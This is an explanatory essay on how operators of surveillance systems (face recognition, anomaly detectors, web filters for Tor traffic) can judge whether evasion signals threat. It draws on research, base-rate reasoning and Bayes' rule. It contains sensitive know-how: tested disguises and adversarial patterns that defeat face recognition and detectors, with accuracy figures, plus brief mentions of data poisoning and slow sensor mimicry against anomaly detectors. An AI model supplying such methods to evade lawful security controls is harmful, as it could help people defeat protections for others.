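# How AI Systems Should Interpret Deliberate Attempts to Evade Them

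## What it means to evade an AI system

To evade an AI system is to deliberately stop it from observing, identifying or classifying someone as it otherwise would. Such systems include facial recognition cameras, programs that search network traffic for intruders, and models trained on data about the public. Their operators have to decide how to interpret evasion, because the same act can come from someone planning a crime or from someone who would rather not be watched.

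A pedestrian in London sees a police sign announcing live facial recognition and pulls her scarf up over her nose. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reports that police there scanned more than 3 million faces in the twelve months to September 2025 and compared them with a watchlist of about 17,000 people. An officer may think she is on that list, or is about to do something that would put her on it. She may instead object to being scanned without being asked, and a scarf is the easiest way to refuse. Such an objection would not be unusual, and TechRadar's *If you visit the London Underground, your face may be scanned* advised ordinary passengers on how to avoid the cameras. She may also just be cold and not trying to evade the system at all.

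### Four kinds of evasion

Sensor evasion keeps a sensor from getting a usable reading. The scarf is one example, and another is putting a phone in a refrigerator, which blocks its signal. The law professor Elizabeth Joh notes in *Privacy Protests* (2013) that Edward Snowden, who leaked National Security Agency documents, reportedly asked his visitors to do this. Adversarial clothing is a special case. It is printed with patterns meant to make computer vision miss or misread the wearer, so the camera gets a sharp picture that the software can't use.

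Obfuscation leaves the sensor alone but adds misleading, ambiguous or useless data to make the true data harder to find or use. For example, someone can put small spelling errors into her name and address in online records. *A Tack in the Shoe and Taking Off the Shoe* (2009), by the sociologist Gary Marx, gives the example of holding down computer keys to appear productive. Altering data so that a model trained on them behaves differently or worse is called data poisoning.

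An opt-out is a declared refusal to have one's data collected or used, made through a channel that the law or the operator provides. It is the only kind of evasion that a person carries out by telling the operator about it. In 2020, Clearview AI, a company that copied billions of photographs from the web to build a face search engine, required people to send it an image of their government identification to opt out, as Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) report in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*.

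Defeating a security control means bypassing a barrier or record that protects a system or other people, such as a login, access rule or audit log. Marx's workplace examples include walking into a restricted building behind someone who has access, and using another employee's name and password.

The same object can be used for more than one kind of evasion. Wearing a wig in front of a street camera is sensor evasion. According to US federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past ID.me, a service that checks faces for state benefit agencies, in a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. There, the wigs helped him defeat a control on access to public money. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes the case.

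### How a camera system finds and names a face

Detection means finding a face in a picture, and identification means working out whose it is. *SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021) divides the process into five stages. First, the operator collects images from cameras or the web. Software then finds the faces, crops out the background and puts the faces into a standard form. The third stage, done in advance, is training a neural network called the feature extractor, usually on millions of labelled faces. The network turns a face into a list of numbers, and it is trained to give nearly the same list for two photographs of one person and clearly different lists for two people. Fourth, the operator runs the faces it wants to recognise through this network and stores the resulting lists with names in a reference database. Finally, when someone passes a camera, the system computes a list for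 that person's face, finds the nearest one in the database and reports a match if the two are close enough.

The system outputs *C*(*F*(*G*(*x*)), *D*), where *x* is the image, *G* the preprocessing, *F* the feature extractor, *D* the database and *C* the matching step. A person *P* has evaded the system when it receives an image of *P* and returns any answer other than *P*.

In British police deployments, the watchlist is the database. The software gives each comparison a similarity score, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch. A possible match alerts an officer, who compares the two images. The system blurs the faces of people not on the list and immediately deletes their biometric data, according to the government's guide *Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2025).

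People can evade the system at each stage. The scarf works at detection, as does the dramatic makeup that the artist Adam Harvey, one of Joh's examples, used to confuse face-finding software. *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* (2016) gives a good reason for acting this early: a system can learn nothing about a face it never detects, but a social network that detects a face it can't name may ask the uploader's friends who it is. Specially printed eyeglass frames can work later, at identification, so that the wearer matches nobody or is mistaken for someone else. Doctored photographs posted online, a form of obfuscation, affect the extractor's training or the reference database. An opt-out, if the operator honours it, removes a person's entry from that database or prevents it from being added.

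Face recognition acts as a security control mainly in face verification, the kind of check that unlocks a phone. Wenger and colleagues treat verification as a special case in which the database holds a single user, who has agreed to the comparison. Someone who fools this check gains access to what it protects, while someone who fools a street camera only stays anonymous.

A watchlist system does not react to the scarf itself. If the software finds no face, or finds one that matches nobody, it sends no alert, just as it sends none for a bare-faced passer-by who isn't on the watchlist. A threat signal is an observation that a system counts as evidence of harmful intent or conduct. The scarf becomes one only if someone or something else is looking for it, such as an officer standing by the van or a second program that searches for unusual behaviour.

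### How an anomaly detector flags the unusual

Programs of this sort are anomaly detectors. They learn from past records what is normal and flag whatever departs from it, rather than looking for a known face or method of attack. The simplest version keeps an average μ and a standard deviation σ (a measure of the usual spread) for some quantity, and scores each new observation *x* as *z* = (*x* − μ)/σ. Suppose each employee in an office opens about 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 10. An employee who opens 90 scores 5, and a detector with a threshold of 3 flags her. More complex detectors track many quantities at once and learn the norm for themselves, but they also measure distance from it.

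The norm can also be a person's own past results. Marx describes the biological passport that the World Anti-Doping Agency and cycling's governing body adopted in 2008. It builds a statistical profile of each rider from a series of tests and compares later results with that baseline. Testers no longer have to look for every new drug, including those that nobody has yet identified. However, a high score shows only that a result is rare, not why. Human suspicion has much the same weakness. Joh observes that suspicious behaviour is often just unusual behaviour, so police judgments about it are largely hunches about abnormality.

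Sensor evasion appears to an anomaly detector as a gap in the data, such as a phone that goes offline every evening. An opt-out may leave the detector with no baseline for the person at all. Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which website, makes its user stand out in an office where nobody else runs it, but would hide her in one where everybody did. Obfuscation is easy to spot when the false data are clumsy, but false data added patiently can shift what the detector treats as normal. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while an industrial plant's detector is retraining, so that real attacks later go unnoticed. An intruder who wipes an audit log, which is a security control, removes the records the detector needed.

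### The citizen and the criminal

Joh calls innocent evasion a privacy protest, meaning an act that blocks or thwarts government surveillance for reasons unrelated to crime. These reasons may be political, philosophical, idiosyncratic "or just paranoid". Joh sorts evasive acts into four types and finds that both criminals and protesters use all four.

| Move | What the person does | Without a crime | With one |
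|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Finds out whether anyone is watching | A driver checks her car for a GPS tracker | A drug seller makes a new buyer sample the goods, which undercover police normally may not do |
| Avoidance | Keeps to places and tools that the surveillance does not reach | An activist buys a prepaid phone | A drug dealer buys the same phone |
| Blocking | Cuts off access to the information | A pedestrian wears makeup that confuses face software | A shoplifter lines a bag with foil to beat the anti-theft scanner |
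| Masking | Supplies false information | An internet user misspells her own name | A fishing captain fakes his GPS position in closed waters |

These moves do not line up exactly with the four kinds of evasion. Blocking is mostly sensor evasion and masking is mostly obfuscation. Discovery can look just as suspicious, but by itself it evades nothing, since the watcher still gets the reading. The table omits opt-outs. It also omits crimes of protest, because Joh's definition excludes anyone who smashes a camera or buys illegal detection equipment, however sincere the objection. The distinction is a fine one, since the blocking moves Joh mentions include a thirty-dollar GPS jammer, which is illegal in the United States, as Joh acknowledges in a footnote.

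Marx had already made the central point in a 2003 article that Joh quotes: a citizen protecting her privacy and a criminal avoiding detection will probably use the same moves. He calls these moves neutralization, and his standard example is a suspect who steps on a tack hidden in his shoe to upset a lie detector. Marx lists twelve techniques, four of which correspond to Joh's. The others are piggybacking on someone who qualifies, switching one person's result for another's, distorting the input, breaking the device, refusing, explaining away a bad result, colluding with the watchers, and turning surveillance back on them. His list is broader than Joh's because it covers employers and shops as well as the police, and includes plain cheating, such as handing over someone else's clean urine. Marx does not presume guilt on either side, and notes that some neutralization breaks moral or legal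 rules, as does some surveillance.

Joh separates the protester from the criminal by intention, which an observer of the act cannot see. This makes it hard to fix the problem she complains of, that American search law hardly distinguishes the two. She allows that some acts are so burdensome or extreme that they have little innocent use. Someone who grafts skin onto their fingertips is probably a fugitive, while someone who coats them with superglue may not be. But even an act as extreme as building an entire false identity, with a matching address and bank account, can be innocent, since the person may be fleeing an abusive spouse.

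### Why security researchers say "attacker"

Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can make models fail, call anyone who alters an input to change a model's output an attacker. The term comes from how they set up their problems. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) describes an abstract game in which a defender has a model that makes predictions and an attacker succeeds by causing a labelling error. The game leaves out motive, which doesn't matter for engineering purposes. The mathematics of a printed pattern is the same whatever the wearer's motive, and imagining a determined opponent helps a designer learn how badly a model can fail. So even Wenger and colleagues, writing about tools that help people escape unwanted recognition, give their user "the role of an attacker".

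The word "evade" is often accurate. In the second half of 2020, for example, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people in order to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently.

Outside the game, though, the word assumes that the operator's purpose is the standard of correctness. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, the US standards agency, classify evasion as an integrity violation, in which someone forces a system to misperform "against its intended objectives". That definition applies whether or not the objectives are good, so a dissident who covers her face in front of a secret policeman's camera violates the system's integrity just as the man in the wigs does.

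The word also suggests that a system is better if it is harder to evade, and that people who try to evade it have bad intentions. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good?*, looked for these beliefs in the social impact statements of 88 papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these statements, 62 treated resistance to attack as good in itself, whatever the system was for. In addition, 38 portrayed attackers as bad and defenders as good, 8 rejected that view, and the other 42 were unclear. The four researchers classified the statements themselves, and a few paragraphs written to satisfy a conference rule are weak evidence of anyone's values, but the gap between 38 and 8 is large.

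The assumptions matter because engineers act on them. Albert and colleagues point out in the 2020 paper that a face recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so an engineer who hardens it against the robber also hardens it against the protester. They describe how a repressive government could improve its software until it recognises people in masks. Dissidents could then turn to adversarial clothing and later to printed eyeglasses, and the government could switch to identifying people by their irises or their walk.

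Studying the altered input more closely is also unlikely to reveal the motive. *SHERLOC* (2026) presents a method for inferring an attacker's characteristics from the attacks left behind. Different attackers can leave the same traces, which limits exact recovery, so the method reconstructs a hypothetical attacker who would have behaved in the same way. The characteristics it infers are technical settings, and the person's reasons are even harder to recover.

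### What an operator has to decide

An operator who stops using the word "attacker" still has to decide whether and how to respond to the scarf. That decision involves several questions, which are best answered in this order because a mistake on an early one makes the later answers unreliable.

1. Did the person try to evade the system at all? Scarves are warm, and cameras fail without anyone's help.
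2. If so, how much does the act show? That depends on how much more common it is among people who pose a threat than among people who do not, and on how rare the dangerous ones are to begin with.
3. Did the act defeat a security control? Using a colleague's password can harm others in a way that covering one's own face does not.
4. Does the law protect the act, and what may the police infer from it? Opt-outs and deliberately false data need separate answers here.
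5. If the act does carry statistical information, may the operator fairly hold it against this particular person?
6. Which response fits: none, a second look, a request to uncover, a refusal of service, a call to the police?
7. How will the operator learn afterwards that it was wrong? Someone stopped without cause may complain, but a threat that slipped past leaves no complaint, and neither does a pedestrian who quietly takes another street.

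## Telling whether someone tried to evade

An operator has to infer intent from readings that are missing or odd, such as a frame with people in it but no detected faces, a phone that has stopped reporting its position, or a login from an unexpected country. Someone may have caused these deliberately, but they also occur when nobody is trying to evade, and an operator who doesn't know how often that happens will suspect evasion too often.

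### Readings that go missing by themselves

Even good face recognition can fail to identify people who aren't hiding. When British police tested it on London streets in 2022, the software correctly identified 89% of test subjects and missed the rest, even though the day was sunny, according to *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2025).

Petrelli and her colleagues, from Sheffield Hallam University and two Italian universities, also ran their own trials. In the first, fourteen people walked down a corridor lit by harsh spotlights, around a hall with a camera high in one corner, and up to a camera at face height, as at passport control. Two open-source recognition models identified every bare face correctly at the face-height camera, but in the corridor one model identified no more than 70% of them. Some faces are also harder to recognize than others.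 In a later trial, one man was eight times as difficult to identify as the easiest woman in his group, although he had paused in front of the camera for a few seconds. The researchers found nothing in the video to explain the difference.

Grother, who evaluates face recognition at NIST, lists very poor images, long-term ageing, children and injuries as the main remaining sources of error. Rain on the lens, fog and low sun all make images poor. Biometric Update's *Algorithmic schmutz hurts detection of male face more than female* describes an experiment suggesting that poor images can stop software from finding a face at all. Three University of Maryland scientists deliberately corrupted photographs, and products from Google, Microsoft and Amazon then had more trouble detecting the faces, particularly masculine-looking ones.

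People cover their faces for reasons that have nothing to do with cameras. They wear medical masks when they are ill, niqabs because of their faith, and scarves in cold weather. Some of these coverings affect software less than one would expect. In Petrelli and colleagues' laboratory tests, masks that left the eyes and the bridge of the nose visible did not prevent recognition, and every disguise that worked hid both. The London pedestrian's scarf might therefore have no effect on such software.

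Dirty safety goggles did much better. The team added them to the trials after a colleague wearing a dusty pair failed to unlock a phone. Ordinary accessories also had an effect. The researchers built glasses and hats that shine light, and filmed people wearing them both lit and unlit. The unlit glasses lowered the best system's accuracy on white participants from 100% to 73%, and an unlit cap lowered it to 64%.

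Fashion may also make it harder to tell who is trying to evade. Nick Tidball, a co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, says in Ynetnews' *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* that one celebrity wearing an anti-surveillance garment to a high-profile event could make the style popular. Many people would then wear the patterns because they had seen them on someone famous.

Innocent causes are probably more common away from cameras. Phones run out of battery and lose their signal in tunnels. Many employers require a virtual private network, or VPN, which sends a user's traffic through another computer, so that websites record that computer's location instead of the user's. A bank may record a customer as being in Frankfurt when she is working at home in Leeds.

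Privacy settings that are on by default are even weaker evidence that someone tried to evade, since the user may not know they exist. Apple's Safari browser blocks third-party cookies, the small files that advertisers use to follow people between websites, unless the user turns this off. A missing cookie is therefore mostly evidence of which browser someone uses.

### Missing the person and missing the name

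An adversarial pattern on a shirt may defeat a person detector and do nothing to facial recognition, though news reports often describe such clothing as fooling facial recognition. A person detector draws a box around anything it classifies as a human being, without identifying the person. Facial recognition crops out the shirt before it compares faces. The show notes of the Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, an interview with the security researcher Bill Swearingen, make the same distinction.

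A person can also try to evade a system and still be detected. The Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* covers Reflectacles, glasses that block, absorb or reflect the infrared light some cameras use to map faces. According to justNICE, a secondary source, the glasses defeated the face login on Apple and Windows devices at every attempt, but in Mozilla's test they did not stop an AI camera from detecting a human.

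The two failures look different in the operator's log. If the person detector fails, there is no entry, but if only identification fails, the log shows that someone was there, with either no name or someone else's name.

### Patterns that hide a person or a car

Swearingen's project, noRecognition, produces prints meant to stop software from detecting the people or objects they cover. He says he has run about 31 million tests and has patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detection programs he tried, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). The programs include software used in systems associated with Flock, whose roadside cameras read number plates, and Axon, which makes police body cameras.

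The tests were digital, and they don't show that one shirt can beat all eleven detectors. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East for *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) that a pattern that beats one model often fails against others. He was still looking for a single pattern that works across many.

The most specific figures are second-hand, from *DarkCogswell* (2026), a post on the radio amateur's blog hamradio.my. According to the post, five of the eleven programs find people, four find faces and two identify them. In simulation, full-coverage garments evaded a person detector taken from a real surveillance camera in 148 of 240 trials (61.7%), and evaded YOLOv5, a widely used open-source detector, 90% of the time. Any large garment hides part of the body, so the project also tests a plain black garment of the same size and counts only the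 difference as the pattern's effect. The 61.7% figure does not yet subtract the plain garment's result.

A camera also has many frames in which to detect someone. If a pattern escapes detection in 61.7% of frames and each frame is an independent trial, the chance of escaping ten frames in a row is 0.617¹⁰, or about 0.8%. At 90% per frame, it is about 35%. The real chances are higher because neighbouring frames resemble each other, but a wearer who walks past turns and changes distance, the fabric folds, and a single detection may be enough to set off an alert. According to the blog, a pattern made for a small image also loses its fine detail when the wearer is 50 metres from an ordinary high-definition camera.

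The physical test took place on 7 August 2026 at Def Con, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Swearingen and Donut Media, a car channel, wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. Swearingen says the camera recorded the Yaris, but the software did not classify it as a car. This matters because Flock says its software can recognise a vehicle by its make, colour, damage and stickers as well as its plate. But it was a single test, as Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was A Car* (2026) points out, and Donut Media had not yet released its video. One success doesn't show how often the pattern works, or whether it would work at another distance or angle.

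*This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, gives an independent account of a shirt by the Berlin artist Simon Weckert. Koebler stood in front of a camera running YOLO, which drew a green box around him labeled "PERSON". The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away. The same thing happened on the second try.

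This is good evidence that the shirt can defeat that detector when someone holds it up to the camera, but little evidence of how well it works when someone wears it across a square. Weckert made it in response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a Berlin underground station. The police have not said which software they run, so he does not claim that the shirt works there. He plans a new pattern for every new version of YOLO.

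### Disguises that hide a name

Petrelli and colleagues tested the other failure, in which the camera captures a face but the software cannot identify it. Six product designers, who were not told how the software works, proposed 120 ways to avoid recognition. The researchers mocked up and tried 50, then turned the most promising into seven disguises. These included light-up glasses and hats, and snoods, which were tubes of thin printed fabric pulled over the whole face. The researchers then filmed 39 people walking up to a face-height camera, the easiest of their three settings for the software. Each person was filmed bare-faced and in ten other conditions, with the light-up glasses and hats tested both lit and unlit.

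The table gives accuracy for the 22 white participants, the largest group. The two middle columns use whichever system did best against each disguise. The last column uses one newer system for every disguise, with about 3,000 faces on file instead of 39.

| Worn at the camera | Best system, 2023 | Best system, 2024 | One newer system, about 3,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 95% |
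| Light-up glasses, switched off | 73% | 86% | 81% |
| Hat that floods the face with light | 55% | 45% | 24% |
| Dusty goggles | 40% | 68% | 24% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% | 95% | 68% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% | 90% | 30% |
| Snood with lines | 18% | 76% | 20% |

The last column is closest to real use, because an operator cannot choose a different system for each disguise and police watchlists hold thousands of faces. With only the 39 participants in the database, the same system identified 62% of the white participants in the lined snood, compared with 20% with the larger database. It still recognised nearly all of them bare-faced.

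The kind of failure also changed, because the older software often missed the face, while the newer software usually finds it but gets the name wrong. Against the snood with blobs, the most accurate system of 2023 found only 6 faces in all the video of white participants, compared with 391 when they were bare-faced. Accuracy here counts only the names the software gives, so the 33% is based on those six detections. The newer system found 338 faces behind the same snood, nearly as many as without it, but still named only 30% of the wearers correctly.

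The lit hat worked better on white participants, bringing the best 2023 system down to 55% for them but only to 75% for black participants, perhaps because the light washed out pale faces and brought out the features of dark ones. But there were just eight black and nine brown participants, so one person moves a result by more than ten percentage points. Goggles worked in every group. With the larger database, the newer system named 11% of brown and 12% of black participants wearing them.

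Misidentification can cause trouble for someone who has done nothing. The systems together mistook bare-faced white participants for one bearded Indian man 55 times, and disguised white participants for him about 950 times. There were ten disguised clips for every bare-faced one, so the rate per clip did not quite double. If he were on a watchlist, officers would keep stopping other people in his place. If someone else on the watchlist wore a snood, officers might go looking for the bearded man instead.

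The team used only open-source software so that images of the participants' faces never left its computers. The team expects commercial systems to do better, which would make these disguises less effective against them.

### Security theatre or visible protest

The security technologist Bruce Schneier worries that adversarial clothing is mostly security theatre, which makes people feel protected without protecting them. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he argues that nobody should trust these products without serious testing. Even a tested pattern may stop working when the software changes, and he doesn't want people to rely on it by mistake.

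There is good evidence for the second point. The best systems went from identifying 18% of the white participants in the lined snood to 76% within about a year, though the larger database undid much of that gain. Koebler also notes that many older techniques no longer work. The Italian label Cap_able released a video of its clothes defeating face detection. The face recognition company NtechLab then ran its own software on the footage and said it had found every face, according to Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*. NtechLab had an obvious interest in that result because it sells such software, but a Cap_able customer might well walk past cameras that use software like NtechLab's.

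The designers reply that hiding is only part of the purpose. In Domus' *A fashion brand wants to make you invisible to AI surveillance systems* (2026), Cap_able says its garments "are not designed to be neutral" and are meant to communicate. Weckert wants to teach people about surveillance and show them they can push back. Schneier's own post quotes a commentator, Bell, who concedes that nobody has properly tested the products but calls fashion "a visible sign of resistance".

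Both sides can be right, since a shirt that fails to hide its wearer may still display a message. Swearingen's customers seem to want both the concealment and the message. TechSpot reports that Swearingen felt uneasy about attending a protest because cameras might track the participants. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that he told his Def Con audience on his opening slide that cameras had logged their faces that day and that "You can't opt out". By 4 September, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 to his crowdfunding campaign, which had a $5,000 goal.

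Someone who wears such a shirt without expecting it to work is expressing an opinion about cameras, not trying to evade detection. If a camera detects her as usual, the shirt has not interfered with it.

### What a rule against evasion would catch

Suppose a shopping centre tells its guards to question anyone who tries to evade its cameras. If a shirt defeats the person detector, the software reports an empty floor, as it would if nobody were there, and has nothing to flag. The wearer is still in the footage, but the centre bought the software so that guards would not have to watch it all. If a disguise defeats only the face matching, the software detects the wearer but treats them like any other shopper who isn't on the watchlist.

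The rule therefore applies to people whose evasion failed and to people whose clothes are conspicuous enough for a guard to notice. Many in the second group wanted to be noticed. Someone determined to pass unseen has better options than brightly patterned clothes. Petrelli and colleagues tested the goggles because they reasoned that a person dressed as a maintenance worker could wear them in the street without attracting attention. Carscoops describes a clear number-plate sticker, shown by the journalist Benn Jordan, that disrupts automated plate readers but leaves the plate legible to people. Even a police officer directly behind the car would probably not notice the sticker.

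The centre could add software that looks for the disguise itself, which can work when the disguise has a known form. For example, a face printed on a T-shirt can serve as a false face at a border gate, and researchers detect it by comparing where the software finds faces with where it finds bodies. Biometric Update's *T-shirts have become a facial recognition threat* reports that their method made no errors on their own database. This is a sensible precaution at a staffed gate that checks identity, but on a street, people usually wear such shirts for ordinary reasons, such as liking a band.

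Adversarial prints are harder to detect. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that operators can't train their software on them, and he generates a separate pattern for each garment he sells. A filter trained on published examples would mostly find the weaker patterns, along with any ordinary fabric that resembles them.

The argument applies only where there is no reason to expect a particular reading. At an office gate, there should be a face for every badge, and a coastguard expects a position from every ship that must carry a tracker, so a successful evasion in these places leaves a gap. An operator can create similar expectations by adding a second sensor, such as a doorway counter. If the counter registers 40 people and the camera software finds 39, the difference shows that the software missed someone, but not that the person meant to evade it.

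### From a missing reading to an attempt

By itself, the gap is weak evidence of evasion. Suppose 10,000 employees pass an office face gate in a day, and the gate fails to recognise 5% of those who are not hiding, the bare-faced error rate in the last column of the table. Another 20 employees wear dusty goggles to avoid recognition, and the gate misses 76% of them. It will then fail to recognise about 500 people who were not hiding and about 15 who were, so only about 3% of the failures come from evasion. Better software would raise that share, but the operator could not say by how much without knowing the failure rate on its own cameras.

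Flagging someone for evasion requires evidence of what the person did, in addition to the missing sensor data. The first check is whether other people's readings failed at the same time and place. If they did, the camera or the network is probably at fault. If one person's readings fail on every camera for months, the software may simply handle her face badly. Neither check is conclusive, since an evader may happen to arrive during a fault.

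Timing can suggest that someone did try to evade. Petrelli and colleagues' light-up cap let the wearer turn its lights on and off discreetly from a smartwatch. If a face becomes unreadable just before each camera and readable again just after it, weather or religion would be hard to accept as the explanation. The operator should still look at the footage, because the cameras may all be in badly lit doorways.

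| Missing or odd reading | Innocent causes to rule out | Better evidence of an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No face found, or no match | Poor light, steep camera angle, mask, niqab, glasses, injury | The person covers up on reaching the camera and uncovers after it |
| Phone stops reporting its position | Flat battery, tunnel, weak signal | The gaps begin at the same place each time, while other phones there still report |
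| Login from an unexpected country | Employer's VPN, travel | The user switches to a new location after each refusal |
| No tracking cookie | Browser default | The user changed the setting after a notice about tracking |
| Number plate unread | Mud, snow, glare, a damaged plate | An inspection finds a film that affects cameras and not people |

The person's own words are often better evidence than any of these. If someone says she wears the shirt to avoid cameras, her intent is settled. Staff can also ask, but being questioned by a uniformed guard is a burden on someone who was only dressed for the cold, and a person who dislikes the camera may refuse to answer for the same reason.

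Possession of a specialised object is weaker evidence of intent than it looks. The print on a noRecognition hoodie shows what its designer intended, but the wearer may have bought it as a joke, borrowed it or put it on because they were cold. An officer who saw the London pedestrian read the sign and then pull up her scarf would have much better grounds for thinking that she meant to avoid the scan, even if the scarf didn't work, but he still wouldn't know why she wanted to avoid it.

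## Estimating what an act of evasion shows

Suppose the officer did watch the London pedestrian read the sign and pull up her scarf, and he is right that she meant to avoid the scan. He wants to know how likely she is to be on the watchlist. He could easily confuse this with how likely someone on the watchlist would be to cover up. That probability might be 25% when the probability that she is on the watchlist is 0.5%. Bayes' rule relates the two probabilities.

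### Bayes' rule and the scarf

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, because for every case that fits there are four that don't. In this form,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds that someone poses a threat before anyone considers what she did. They come from the base rate, which is the share of a population that has the property in question. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the act is among people who pose a threat than among people who do not. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which take the act into account. With *T* for "poses a threat", *E* for "evades" and a vertical bar for "given that", the full formula is

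P(*T* | *E*) / P(not *T* | *E*) = [P(*T*) / P(not *T*)] × [P(*E* | *T*) / P(*E* | not *T*)].

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera in one day, and the police want 20 of them. A quarter of the wanted people cover their faces, as do 1% of everyone else. The likelihood ratio is therefore 25. The prior odds that a person is wanted are 20 to 99,980, or about 1 to 5,000, so a covered face raises them to only about 1 to 200. In total, 5 wanted people and about 1,000 others cover their faces, so about 0.5% of the people with covered faces are wanted.

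The officer is right to treat the scarf as evidence, since it raised the chance that she is wanted from 0.02% to 0.5%, but she probably isn't. For her to be more likely wanted than not, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed about 5,000. Even if every wanted person covered up, that would require fewer than 20 of the other 99,980 passers-by to do the same.

On a colder day, 10% of innocent people might wear scarves over their faces. Then 5 of about 10,000 people with covered faces are wanted, or 0.05%, and the likelihood ratio drops to 2.5. The ratio drops only because innocent people cover their faces more often, and a security team has little reason to record how often they do.

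The share of wanted people who cover up is harder to measure, because the police only know about the ones they find. If officers check only people with covered faces, every wanted person they find will have a covered face. In their records, 100% of wanted people will cover up, when the true share is 25%. This raises the apparent likelihood ratio to 100 and makes the rule look more accurate than it is.

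A likelihood ratio can also be less than 1, in which case the act is evidence of innocence. Brightly patterned adversarial clothing may be an example. If one passer-by in 1,000 wears it to make a point about cameras, but only one wanted person in 10,000 will risk the attention it attracts, the ratio is 0.1, and an officer should be less suspicious of the wearer than of someone in ordinary clothes. Nobody has measured these rates, but an operator who treats every form of evasion as a sign of guilt is assuming that wanted people wear such clothing at a higher rate than other people do.

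Whether to act on a one-in-200 chance depends on how much harm would come from acting mistakenly and from mistakenly doing nothing, but an operator can't weigh those harms without a rough idea of the chance.

### Alarms that are mostly false

People tend to neglect the base rate even when someone has just told them what it is, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Only one person in 10,000 has the disease, so a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Healthy people are so numerous that the 1% of them who test positive far outnumber the sick.

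He then applied the same reasoning to programs that search computer logs for intruders. He imagined a small office network with a few dozen users and a million log entries a day. There are two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten entries. Grouping the entries in tens gives 100,000 events a day, so the base rate of attempted intrusions is 2 in 100,000.

Suppose a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless events. Its alarms then have a likelihood ratio of 100,000, compared with 25 for the scarf, but only 66% of them are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that figure falls to 58%. If it still catches every intrusion but the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, it produces about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real. The false alarm rate therefore matters far more than the detection rate.

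Axelsson knew of no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he turned to research on people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. It suggested that when half the alarms are false, most operators have lost faith in the system. He expected a security officer to learn to ignore the alarms, including the real ones. According to the abstract of *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every alert is expensive for managers because so many are false, but a detector is useless if everyone ignores its alerts. The paper proposes policies based on how long to wait before responding.

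The office network is hypothetical, and Axelsson chose its numbers because they seemed reasonable. He concedes that they may not suit an anomaly detector that looks for a stolen identity. An intruder who works under an employee's name for a week produces many odd events that a detector can combine. His argument is strongest where the system judges each event separately and real attacks are rare. It therefore applies well to a street camera and to efforts like SKYNET, the US National Security Agency's program for finding terrorist couriers in phone records, but less well to a public website, where hostile traffic can be common.

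### Malicious requests from Tor

Tor sends a user's traffic through a chain of volunteer computers, called relays, so that no single relay can link the user to the site she is visiting. The only address visible to the website is that of the last relay, the exit node. Many people share each exit node's address. These addresses are public, so a website's operator can easily tell that a visitor is using Tor.

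Akamai, a company that delivers web pages for other businesses, published figures in 2015 from which one can calculate a likelihood ratio. *The Akamai slide Alec posted* (Fifield, 2016), a message to a Tor mailing list, reproduces them. Akamai counted about 535 billion legitimate requests and 47 million malicious ones. Tor carried 0.04% of the legitimate requests and 1.26% of the malicious ones, so a malicious request was about 30 times as likely as a legitimate one to come through Tor. The prior odds that a request was malicious were about 1 to 11,400. Multiplying by 30 gives odds of about 1 to 380 for a request that came through Tor, which matches Akamai's own figure.

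These numbers are close to those in the invented scarf example. Coming from Tor was, by ordinary standards, a strong signal that a request was malicious, but blocking Tor would have turned away about 380 legitimate requests for every malicious one. It would also have missed the 98.74% of malicious requests that came from elsewhere.

Akamai's slide confusingly suggested that one in every 380 Tor exit nodes had sent malicious requests. Ian Goldberg, whose question Fifield was answering, pointed out that this would mean about three exit nodes were responsible for all of Tor's malicious traffic. The report's tables actually count requests, so a likelihood ratio calculated from them can't be used to judge addresses or people.

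A year later, Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, reported a very different figure. Its chief executive, Prince, wrote in *The Trouble with Tor* (2016) that 94% of the requests it received through Tor were malicious. He was counting automated requests that harm customers, such as comment spam, fake ad clicks, copying of a site's content and scans for weak passwords, not visits to controversial pages. If that is right, the base-rate problem disappears for requests, since nearly all those arriving through Tor are hostile.

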